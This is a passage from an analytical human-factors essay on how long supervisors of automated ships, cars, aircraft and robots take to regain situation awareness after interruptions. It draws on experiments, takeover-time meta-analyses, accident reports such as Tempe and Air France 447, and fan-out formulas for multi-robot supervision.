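Once supervisors have found a change, they have to understand it, fit it into the rest of the situation and judge what will happen next. These steps correspond to Endsley's levels of comprehension and projection. The typical errors are failing to assimilate the change and failing to respond to it. Ben, the other hypothetical operator, may see at once that a thruster has stopped, but he has to consider the wind, the power supply and the load on the remaining thrusters to know whether the ship can hold its position. If the wind has also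 risen during the call, he cannot judge how serious the situation is from either change alone. Errors at this stage can occur without any interruption, as when the supply-vessel operator switched out of automatic control after a thruster failure.

The stages also needn't occur in order. Anna entered her new heading almost at once but was slow to notice the failed thruster. She had reoriented very well, which may have contributed to the delay, since a person who clearly remembers what to do next has little reason to look around first.

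### Remembering or reconstructing

In the experiments by Altmann and Trafton and by Monk and colleagues, the task paused until the person returned, so resuming it was mostly a matter of remembering one's place. Salvucci (2010), in *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption*, objected that theories had treated resumption almost exclusively as a matter of memory. He argued that in many tasks people reconstruct the context by looking at the task again and taking in the information they need to continue. A writer who returns to a report, for example, may reread the last paragraph instead of trying to remember the next sentence. Salvucci built computer models of two tasks to show how reconstruction interacts with ordinary seeing, thinking and moving. He also cautioned that reconstruction is hard to describe in general terms because what a person has to look at depends on the task.

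An interrupted writer can recover their train of thought by rereading the paragraph, but a supervisor needs to do more than recall their earlier picture of the ship, because it may no longer be true. Salvucci and Taatgen addressed this difference in their theory of threaded cognition, which shares much with memory for goals. They argued that an interruption displaces the temporary information a person needs for a task, such as the positions of the aircraft they are following. The person can rehearse this information or use cues to recall it in a static task, but in a dynamic task it quickly goes out of date and they have to rebuild it by examining the scene.

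Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, tested these ideas by examining which mental abilities go with good recovery. People who are good at holding information in mind despite distractions should recover best if resumption depends on memory, while people who search a scene quickly should recover best if it depends on reconstruction. The researchers expected memory to matter less and search to matter more as interruptions grew longer.

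The 110 participants watched 12 slowly moving dots and tried to track the five red ones. After 15 to 25 seconds, all the dots stopped and turned black, and the participants clicked on the five they thought had been red. In three-quarters of the trials, simple arithmetic problems hid the display for 5, 15 or 30 seconds just before this choice, while the dots kept moving out of sight. Each participant did eight trials without an interruption and eight with each length of interruption. They also took a memory test, in which they recalled series of letters in order while checking sums between the letters, and a search test, in which they looked for a letter F among Es and rotated Ts. Scores on the two tests were almost completely unrelated.

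Longer interruptions made people both slower and less accurate. After 30 seconds they identified 2.53 of the five dots on average, not far above the 2.08 they would have got by guessing. The two abilities were related to different parts of the recovery:

| Interruption | Ability that went with more correct dots | Ability that went with a faster first choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Memory | Memory |
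| 5 seconds | Memory | Neither clearly |
| 15 seconds | Memory | Search |
| 30 seconds | Memory | Search |

Memory was about as strongly related to accuracy after a 30-second interruption as after none, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Search was related to speed after the longer interruptions, as they had predicted, but only slightly more strongly after 30 seconds than after 15. These relationships were weak. Participants whose memory score was one standard deviation higher identified roughly 0.1 more dots. Those who searched one standard deviation faster made their first choice about a quarter of a second sooner after a 15-second interruption and about 0.3 seconds sooner after a 30-second one. Together, memory and search accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in speed after these longer interruptions.

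Neither account fully fits these results. Memory for goals predicts that people with better memories should resume faster as well as more accurately after an interruption, but they did not. According to threaded cognition, information from before an interruption soon becomes obsolete, yet memory still helped after half a minute. Labonté and Vachon think threaded cognition fits better overall but should give more weight to remembering the earlier scene.

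Memory probably stayed useful partly because the dots moved slowly. Each dot was 48 pixels wide and moved at 4.8 to 12 pixels a second, so it travelled 0.5 to 1.25 times its width in 5 seconds. In 30 seconds it travelled at most 7.5 times its width, on a display 25 times as wide as the dot. An old position was therefore still a useful clue. It might be much less useful in a situation that changes faster, or changes suddenly, as when a thruster trips.

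The task also made memory more important than it would be in a control room. Once all the dots had turned black, nothing on the screen distinguished the right ones, so a participant who remembered nothing could only guess, however well they searched. A DP console still displays the present thruster loads to an operator who has forgotten the earlier ones. On the other hand, the experiment hardly tests memory for *goals*. Labonté and Vachon point out that participants could scarcely have forgotten that they were supposed to follow the red dots. They could, however, forget where the dots were. The theory remains in use, and *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) builds on it to model how people remember to do something later.

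For control room designers, the most useful difference between the accounts is in how they explain what makes an interruption disruptive. If the main problem is a fading goal, the disruption depends on how long the supervisor was away and how much the other task kept them from rehearsing the goal, and it levels off within a minute. If the main problem is an outdated picture, the disruption depends on how much has changed and how easily the supervisor can see it. A two-minute call during which nothing happened could then be less disruptive than a ten-second call during which two thrusters failed. In the experiments with the video recorder, the lag began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds, whereas with the moving dots it was still rising between 15 and 30 seconds. This fits the outdated-picture account, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Labonté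 and Vachon suggest a cleaner test, in which the same task sometimes freezes during the interruption and sometimes continues.

The accounts also imply different aids. If the goal is fading, the supervisor needs a warning long enough to be useful, a note, or a marker on the last thing they touched. The marker would have helped the airline crew who never finished their checklist, but in a changing situation it could do harm by sending Anna straight back to the heading while a thruster was failing. If her picture is outdated, she needs a display from which she can quickly read the ship's present state. Neither aid would show her that a thruster had tripped and restarted during the call, because she never knew about it and the present readings look normal. She would need a record of what happened while she was away.

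## Time needed and time available in cars, ships and aircraft

A slow recovery does no harm if there is time for it. Premise 3 holds that in emergencies there often isn't. Harm threatens when

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{recovery}} + t_{\text{action}} > t_{\text{available}}$$

Detection runs from the start of the failure until the supervisor knows that something needs attention. Recovery runs from then until they understand enough to choose a response, and action is the time they need to carry it out. The stages can overlap, since people may start to act while still working out what is wrong, so adding their durations slightly overestimates the time needed. The available time ends at the last moment when the response can still prevent harm. On a ship, this comes well before the collision, because a moving ship takes time to stop.

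### A margin of thirty seconds

Suppose Anna's ship is 36 metres from a platform when a fault makes the thrusters drive it forward. In this made-up case the ship's speed rises by 0.04 metres per second every second, and full reverse thrust would slow it at the same rate. Stopping then takes as much distance as speeding up did, so Anna has to reverse the thrust before the ship has covered half the gap, or 18 metres. At a constant acceleration *a*, a ship covers a distance of ½*at*² in *t* seconds, which gives

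$$t_{\text{available}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 18}{0.04}} = 30 \text{ seconds}$$

If the first alarm sounds after 10 seconds, about as long as in Fiander's tanker simulations, and Anna needs 3 seconds to give the command, she has 17 seconds to find out what is happening. In the experiment by van der Kleij and colleagues, participants without an aid took 26.4 seconds on average to choose the correct response to an alarm if they had been doing another task until then, and 14.6 seconds if they had been watching. With the slower average, Anna needs 39.4 seconds in all, and the ship hits the platform at about 1.4 metres per second. With the faster average, she needs 27.6 seconds, and the ship stops between 5 and 6 metres short.

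The interruption changes the outcome only if the gap is between about 30 and 62 metres, which is Bainbridge's middle range in this case. With a larger gap, Anna would be in time even after an interruption, and with a smaller one she would be too late even if she had been watching. A weaker push would move this range closer to the platform.

Participants' times also varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 6.6 seconds after an interruption and 7.5 seconds without one. If the times followed a normal distribution, about 8 per cent of the interrupted participants would have met the 17-second limit, compared with 62 per cent of those who had been watching throughout. The rest of both groups would have hit the platform.

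These times do not transfer directly to a ship. The participants were students who had learned the task that day. An experienced operator should read the displays faster, but the students had only nine readings to check. Their alarm was loud, the room was silent and the alarm always came at the end of the scenario, so they could hardly miss it or dismiss it as false. They then counted abnormal readings, looked up the answer in a set of rules and clicked one of six buttons. They may have spent much of the 14.6 seconds counting, which a DP operator does not do, but clicking a button took far less effort than steering a ship clear.

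The researchers also timed only correct responses. Interrupted participants without an aid chose correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those who had been watching, so the average of 26.4 seconds leaves out many people who had not recovered. The difference of about 12 seconds between the two averages is probably a better guide to the effect of an interruption than either average. Even this difference may be too high for an ordinary radio call, because the interrupting task made heavy demands on memory, which van der Kleij and colleagues think made the interruption more harmful.

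### How quickly drivers take the wheel

Researchers have run far more experiments on takeovers in cars than on takeovers at sea. In a car with conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time from this request until the automation reaches its limit, such as a blocked lane. The takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10 per cent.

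*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Takeover time is a poor measure of awareness, however, so this result does not show that drivers recover their awareness in under three seconds, which would make premise 3 hard to defend for cars.

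How long drivers take to resume control depends heavily on how much time they think they have. In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. The slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues draw on a distinction between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. The average therefore includes both drivers who responded as fast as they could and drivers who saw no reason to hurry.

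Takeover time also depended on what drivers were doing before the request. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds, and tasks that mainly required listening or hard thinking had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request. Takeover time therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well drivers understand the road situation, since a demanding mental task should impair that understanding but barely affects takeover time.

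Some of the experimenters found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. A driver who has to take over for the first time after months of commuting has had no such practice.

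Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. Their 26 drivers travelled along a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour, either monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper, and took control when the car prompted them. They were substantially slower than the drivers in earlier studies, and the response times of those reading were longer and more variable than those of drivers monitoring the automation. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017).

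The longest times in this experiment show what a designer can expect from a routine handover, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Nobody had to hurry, so they do not show how quickly the slowest drivers could have taken over in an emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers allow for the whole range of times, not just the average.

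### How quickly drivers understand the road

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured drivers' understanding of traffic separately from their physical movements. The 34 participants watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the middle lane at about 100 kilometres an hour, with mirrors showing the traffic behind. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

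Longer clips helped participants place the right number of cars in roughly the right positions, but this improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. They also checked the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which fits the idea that people work out the general pattern of traffic before studying individual cars. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels nearly 200 metres in 7 seconds and more than 330 in 12.

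Participants had seen nothing of the traffic before each clip began, so they were building awareness rather than recovering it. A driver who has occasionally glanced up from a newspaper may need less time. The speeds were also hard to judge, because no car's speed differed from that of the participant's car by more than 9 kilometres an hour. A car closing much faster would be easier and more important to notice. In other respects the task was easier than a real takeover, because participants only had to watch, not steer.

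Times were similar in experiments on hazards. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers in a simulator either drove throughout or resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden danger appeared. Lu and colleagues report that drivers who resumed control needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who drove throughout. They also cite simulator research in which drivers took up to 20 or 40 seconds to regain fully steady control of the car.

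Put in order, the findings that Lu and colleagues report, their own included, look like this:

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 seconds |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| Driver checks the mirrors | 3 seconds |
| Driver grasps the layout of the traffic | 7–12 seconds |
| Driver detects a hidden hazard as well as someone who never stopped driving | At least 8 seconds |
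| Driver judges the relative speeds of other cars | 20 seconds or more |
| Control of the car becomes fully steady | Up to 20–40 seconds |

The times come from different experiments, and those for layout and speed are viewing times, not times after a takeover request. Even so, the gap between the third and fourth rows is wide. A driver who takes over after 2.72 seconds is probably steering through traffic they have not yet taken in. They may still be safe if they only need to stay in lane, but to decide suddenly whether to change lanes, they need to know what is in the next lane.

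### How much warning drivers get

Researchers who study handovers have come to treat the first touch of the wheel as only part of what the time budget must cover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and propose that cars should calculate the budget for each handover:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

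The buffer is extra time that allows for errors in the prediction and leaves the driver less rushed. Liang and colleagues estimated its size from ten experiments with a recommended time budget. Takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended budget was left after the driver had taken control.

Recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is common in experiments, but some researchers who used it found that drivers had low situation awareness, or doubted that it would be enough for most people on real roads. Suchan and Osterloh (2023), in *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put the minimum at 7 to 10 seconds. They are building a system that tracks a driver's gaze, estimates what the driver has missed and directs attention to it, so that an attentive driver could get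 less warning than a distracted one.

More warning doesn't always help, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, according to Liang and colleagues. Drivers also seem to make little use of extra time before touching the controls. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, increasing the warning from 7 to 15 seconds left the average takeover time at about 3 seconds, although the experimenters still recommended the longer warning. Traffic affects takeover time more clearly. In an earlier experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A telephone conversation added less than half a second at any traffic level.

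Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers on real roads reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average from the pooled experiments. Drivers testing a prototype and expecting it to fail should be quicker than someone reading a newspaper, so this figure is a poor guide to how ordinary owners will respond.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop, unless it has a severe fault. Governments adopted the regulation in 2020 for speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour and later extended it to 130. Ten seconds is within Lu and colleagues' range for grasping the layout of traffic but too short for judging speeds.

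The regulation also requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, so the car does not rely on the driver in the fastest emergencies, and it does not necessarily crash if the driver takes longer than 10 seconds to respond. Bainbridge had called for a similar automatic response in chemical plants that could fail within seconds. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for a car that meets this standard than for one that depends on its driver until the moment of impact, as the test car in Tempe did.

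### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because it could interfere with the test system.

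The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down repeatedly during the drive. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only after the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

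The crash strongly supports premise 2, although the operator's other activity was entertainment rather than work. It supports premise 3 much less, because she spent nearly all the available time looking away. She failed to detect the hazard in time and had barely begun to regain awareness. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An alarm when the system first detected the hazard might have helped, since drivers in urgent simulations often respond within two or three seconds. A list of recent changes would not have helped, because she would have had no time to read it.

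### Incidents at sea

Ships usually move more slowly than cars, and some of the incidents described earlier left operators a lot of time to respond. In the standby incident, the vessel took nearly four minutes to move 34 metres. If it gathered speed steadily, it would have moved less than a metre in the first 30 seconds. An operator at the desk who noticed the standby light could have taken 26 seconds to understand it and still had minutes left. As in Tempe, the actual operator's other task prevented him from detecting the problem.

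A vessel that drifts off because its thrusters have stopped pushing gains speed only from wind, waves and current. A drive-off, in which the thrusters push the vessel the wrong way, can be much faster. Van der Kleij and colleagues chose a drive-off as their example of an emergency with no time for recovery, but the same operator with the same recovery time might cope easily with a drift-off in calm weather.

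The simulator scenarios were based on IMCA's analysis of station-keeping incidents from 1994 to 2003, and two experienced operators checked them for realism. They included thruster failure, a sudden increase in wind, higher waves and a change in wind direction. We can't tell from these triggering events whether anyone was interrupted when the emergency started or how long the operator took to understand it.

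IMCA's later annual reviews have a similar limitation because they sort incidents by cause, such as thrusters, power, computers, position references and human factors. If an operator took 40 seconds to notice a stopped thruster, the incident might be listed under "thrusters", since the thruster failed first, or under "human factors", alongside incidents in which someone pressed the wrong button. The count in either category would not show how many incidents a faster recovery could have prevented.

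The reports also do not give a reliable frequency of incidents, because companies choose whether to report. A rise in reports could mean more incidents, more vessels or more willingness to admit mistakes. Calculating a rate would require the number of hours the same vessels spent on DP, and finding out whether interruptions raise that rate would also require the number of those hours their operators spent interrupted.

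Van der Kleij and colleagues give no amounts for the costs they list, and the only source they cite for them is a conference paper from 2001 on communications. That a loss of position can kill people or stop a rig from drilling is hardly in doubt. But the saving from better recovery would be roughly

$$\text{incidents per year} \times \text{share that faster recovery would prevent} \times \text{average cost}$$

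The argument for recovery tools gives good reason to think the last factor, the cost of accidents, can be large, but it includes no estimate of the middle factor. If that share were close to zero, the tools would save little, however expensive the accidents were.

Acting too soon can also be expensive. A drilling crew that disconnects from the well at the first sign of trouble protects the equipment but may lose days of work if the alarm was false. The operator therefore has a reason to take some time to check, and a tool that helps people recognise harmless changes quickly could save money even when no accident would have happened.

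### Two aircraft accidents

Altmann and Trafton mention that losing one's place in a take-off checklist can be catastrophic, and cite a 1988 NTSB report. They probably mean the report on Northwest Airlines flight 255, which crashed just after take-off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed.

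While the aircraft taxied, controllers assigned a new runway. The crew had to check the take-off figures for that runway, and they missed a turn on the way to it. The NTSB found that they had failed to use the taxi checklist, which required them to confirm the position of the flaps. A warning system should have alerted them as they began the take-off, but it had no electrical power, and the investigators could not establish why.

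This is among the most serious examples of an interruption, but it does not fit the argument for recovery tools well. The crew were operating the aircraft by hand, not supervising a semi-autonomous system. As with the unfinished preflight checklist described earlier, they needed a reminder rather than a list of changes, and they had several minutes to act on one. Automation was involved mainly through the warning that did not sound, which recalls Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarms stop working.

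Air France flight 447 is almost the reverse. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift, and it fell into the sea about 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

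The French investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. No other task had taken the co-pilots away from the controls, and one of them had just been discussing the weather ahead. The handover fits premise 1 well, since the automation met a condition it could not handle and passed control to people. But the BEA also pointed to surprise and to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. More time would not necessarily have helped, because the co-pilots had far longer than the drivers in the takeover experiments and their understanding did not improve.

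The captain's position was closer to the one van der Kleij and colleagues describe. He had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and he returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. A stall warning had been sounding continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped within seconds of his return because the measured airspeed had become too low for the computers to treat as valid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again.

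The captain therefore had less than three minutes to understand a situation in which the most important recent event was no longer audible and the current signals were misleading. A record of the previous two minutes might have helped him, but by then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and it is uncertain whether anyone could have saved it. He had also been resting, as the rules allowed, so his absence was planned and was not the kind of interruption the 2018 argument is about.

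### The objection from hindsight

Explaining all these accidents by saying that the people involved "lost situation awareness" can easily become circular. We infer that they had lost awareness because they crashed, and then say that they crashed because they had lost awareness. No evidence could disprove such an explanation. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into parts that someone could measure.

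Hindsight makes this worse. Investigators know which reading mattered and can compare the crew's actions with what the crew should have known. The crew saw that reading among many others, with nothing to mark it as important. "Loss of awareness" may then describe only what investigators know now that the crew did not know at the time.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that decades of experiments support these concepts and that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also held that awareness is distinct from performance, because someone can understand a situation and still respond badly, or respond well by luck without understanding it.

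Mica Endsley answered critics of her model in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She denied that its three levels are a fixed sequence in which people must perceive everything before they understand anything. Her model also treats system design, automation and workload as influences on awareness. On that view, an investigator who concludes that an operator had poor awareness has not assigned blame and still has to find out what caused it.

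The replies work well for experiments. Lu and colleagues scored how accurately people placed cars on a plan, and nobody crashed, so a bad outcome could not have biased the scores. They also cite several studies in which freeze-method scores correlated with task performance. Van der Kleij and colleagues decided in advance which scenarios would include an interruption, so if the interrupted participants do worse, the interruption is a good candidate for the cause.

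Accident investigators cannot stop the aircraft to question the crew, and they rarely study flights on which people were just as confused but landed safely. This makes it hard to disprove a claim that a crew "lost situation awareness". A claim is much easier to disprove when investigators specify what someone did not know and when. For example, the BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall, based on their control inputs and on a voice recording in which the pilots do not mention the stall warning. A single sentence on the recording in which a pilot identified the stall would have disproved that conclusion.

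### What accident records can show about slow recovery

Described in this more specific way, the cases involve quite different failures:

| Case | What occupied the person | What went wrong | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP standby incident | An unrelated task away from the desk | Nobody detected the problem at first | Minutes |
| Tempe | A television programme | The operator detected the danger too late | 5.6 seconds from the first detection |
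| Northwest 255 | A runway change and other work during taxiing | The crew did not complete a check | Minutes, before take-off |
| Air France 447, co-pilots | No interrupting task | They did not recognise the stall | About 4 minutes |
| Air France 447, captain | A rest break | He did not recognise the stall after returning | Under 3 minutes |

Only the last is clearly a failure to recover awareness after an absence. The sample is small, and famous accidents are a poor guide to ordinary ones, but the table shows that inattention can lead to harm even when recovering awareness is not the slow step. The supervisors in the standby incident and in Tempe needed an earlier alarm, and the Northwest crew needed something to bring them back to the checklist.

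Accident records can show how many seconds an emergency allowed, and sometimes that a person returned to the controls and did not understand what was happening. They can't show how often this happens or what share of slow recoveries end badly, because supervisors who recover in time seldom have accidents and so rarely appear in the records.

They also seldom contain the times that the test for premise 3 requires. A ship's computer can log when a thruster failed, when the alarm sounded and when the operator gave a command, but it does not normally log when the operator put down the telephone or first looked at the right display. The investigators in Tempe could tell when the operator looked up because a camera in the car had filmed her face. With similar recordings from incidents and uneventful watches, researchers could measure how long operators at sea take to regain situation awareness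 and compare that with the time available.

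## How recovery time limits the number of systems one person can supervise

A supervisor with one system loses track of it only when other work intervenes or their attention lapses. With several systems, looking closely at one interrupts the supervision of all the others, so the supervisor is always away from most of them. Premise 2 then holds by design, because the other systems are the other work.

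People can miss changes even when they monitor only two systems. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the U.S. Army, describe an experiment in which participants watched video from a drone and a ground robot while also reporting whenever the icon of a target they had already found changed position on a map. Participants noticed few of these changes. They did worst when an icon moved just as the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed, but they also missed changes while attending to the drone.

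Slow recovery therefore increases the number of supervisors needed, even on days without an emergency. This effect is easier to calculate than the effect on accidents, because a supervisor who spends less time catching up with each system can look after more of them.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from how long a person can ignore a robot. Their example is a simple robot that drives in the compass direction the user gives it until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time (NT) is the time from the last instruction until the robot's performance falls below the lowest level the user will accept. Neglect time is shorter when there are more trees. It is also longer for a robot that drives more slowly, but that robot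 is no more useful, so a long neglect time is not good in itself.

Interaction time (IT) is the time the user needs to bring the robot back to acceptable performance. One robot therefore takes up IT/(IT + NT) of the user's time, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a robot runs acceptably alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it runs, the supervisor has time for six 20-second visits to other robots, so the fan-out is 120/20 + 1, or 7.

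Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing a robot, understanding its situation ("context acquisition"), planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They think context acquisition is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. When a supervisor returns to a robot, context acquisition is situation awareness recovery.

If the 20 seconds in the example cover everything except recovery, and recovery takes another *R* seconds per visit, the formula becomes

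$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + R} + 1$$

With 15 seconds of recovery, each visit takes 35 seconds and fan-out drops from 7 to 4.4. A tool that cut recovery to 5 seconds would raise fan-out to 5.8. Rounded down to whole robots, this means that in practice the supervisor could handle five instead of four.

Even these numbers assume that the supervisor works without a pause. Seven robots at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit to the example gives much smaller teams:

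| Recovery per visit | Total time per visit | Fan-out | Fan-out if busy 70 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 seconds | 25 seconds | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 15 seconds | 35 seconds | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The tool still adds one robot, but the number one person can supervise now rises from three to four. These times are invented to show how the formula works. Applying it to real robots would require measuring all three times.

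### Waiting for the supervisor

The basic formula assumes that each robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added two kinds of waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has lost awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help. If WT is the sum of these waits,

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Waiting caused by lost awareness counts as part of detection, not recovery, in the time budget for emergencies. Cummings and Mitchell call recovery "cognitive reorientation" and include it in interaction time.

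The test of the formula had 12 participants, nine of whom were officer cadets or serving officers. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets within set time windows. Each did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission.

Four groups of three participants each had a different level of automated help. The first had a table of times, and the second had the same information on a timeline. For the third, the software also pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. For the fourth, it armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

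Lost awareness caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. It accounted for an average of 263.7 seconds of waiting, compared with 35.0 seconds in queues and 81.5 seconds between selecting a drone in trouble and sending it a solution. These figures appear to be session totals, not the lengths of single waits. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger area without redirecting it.

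When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of help. The smallest drop was in the group whose drones fired automatically. The participants who received recommendations did surprisingly badly. They kept rearranging the schedule to remove the predicted busy periods and lost track of the drones, and their predicted capacity fell below the four drones they were supervising. Each group had only three people, so this result may be due as much to the individuals as to the software.

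The formula also counts time in queues twice. It adds all waiting to interaction time, as if waiting used up the supervisor's time. That is reasonable for lost awareness, because the researchers counted it only when a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing else. But while one drone waits in a queue, the supervisor is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Queues were the smallest source of waiting, so this probably matters less than the small sample. Cummings and Mitchell also present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones someone could manage.

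The more serious difficulty is that the researchers could not measure recovery time. Their software recorded cursor movements and commands, which showed when a participant was working on a particular drone but not when the participant had understood its situation. Someone who spent 20 seconds working out what was wrong before clicking on anything might have been counted as having lost awareness. The experiment shows that attention to several drones breaks down in ways that hurt performance, but not how much of that harm faster recovery would prevent.

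### Why real teams may be smaller

The formulas treat the systems as identical and independent. A supervisor who moves between different kinds of robot also has to remember what each kind can do, which Olsen and Goodrich expect to make context acquisition harder. Problems also often arrive together, which violates the assumption of independence. A gust that pushes one drone off course will probably push its neighbours off too, so the supervisor has to attend to several drones at once instead of at evenly spaced times.

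Averages can also be misleading. A robot with an average neglect time of 120 seconds may sometimes need help after 20. If it stops and waits, it loses a little time, but if it is about to hit something, a long average neglect time does not prevent the collision.

Another assumption is that the supervisor does nothing but supervise. *Impact of Interruptions* (2023) notes that many systems for supervising robots remotely make this assumption, although more capable robots leave people free for other tasks. It recommends limiting interruptions from secondary tasks to keep the supervisor's workload down. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes managing more robots as one way to use that free time. An employer cannot count the same free minutes towards both extra robots and other duties.

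Recovery time may also grow with the size of the team, since the supervisor stays away from each robot longer and has more of them to keep apart. Suppose recovery takes 2 seconds for every robot in the team, and the other times are as before. With *n* robots,

$$n = \frac{120}{20 + 2n} + 1$$

which gives *n* = 5. A designer who measured recovery with only two robots would find that it took 4 seconds and would predict a fan-out of 6. The sixth robot would make recovery slower for all of them.

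Estimates from experiments vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which operators controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance suffered. Missiles that mostly fly themselves and need an occasional new target take much less of an operator's attention than robots that get stuck behind furniture.

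*Plan or not* (2014) reports much lower figures from a simulated search-and-rescue task in which participants also solved puzzles. Fan-out was 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that could not, which round down to two robots and one. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of the participant's time that a robot takes, so the robots took about 43 and 60 per cent respectively.

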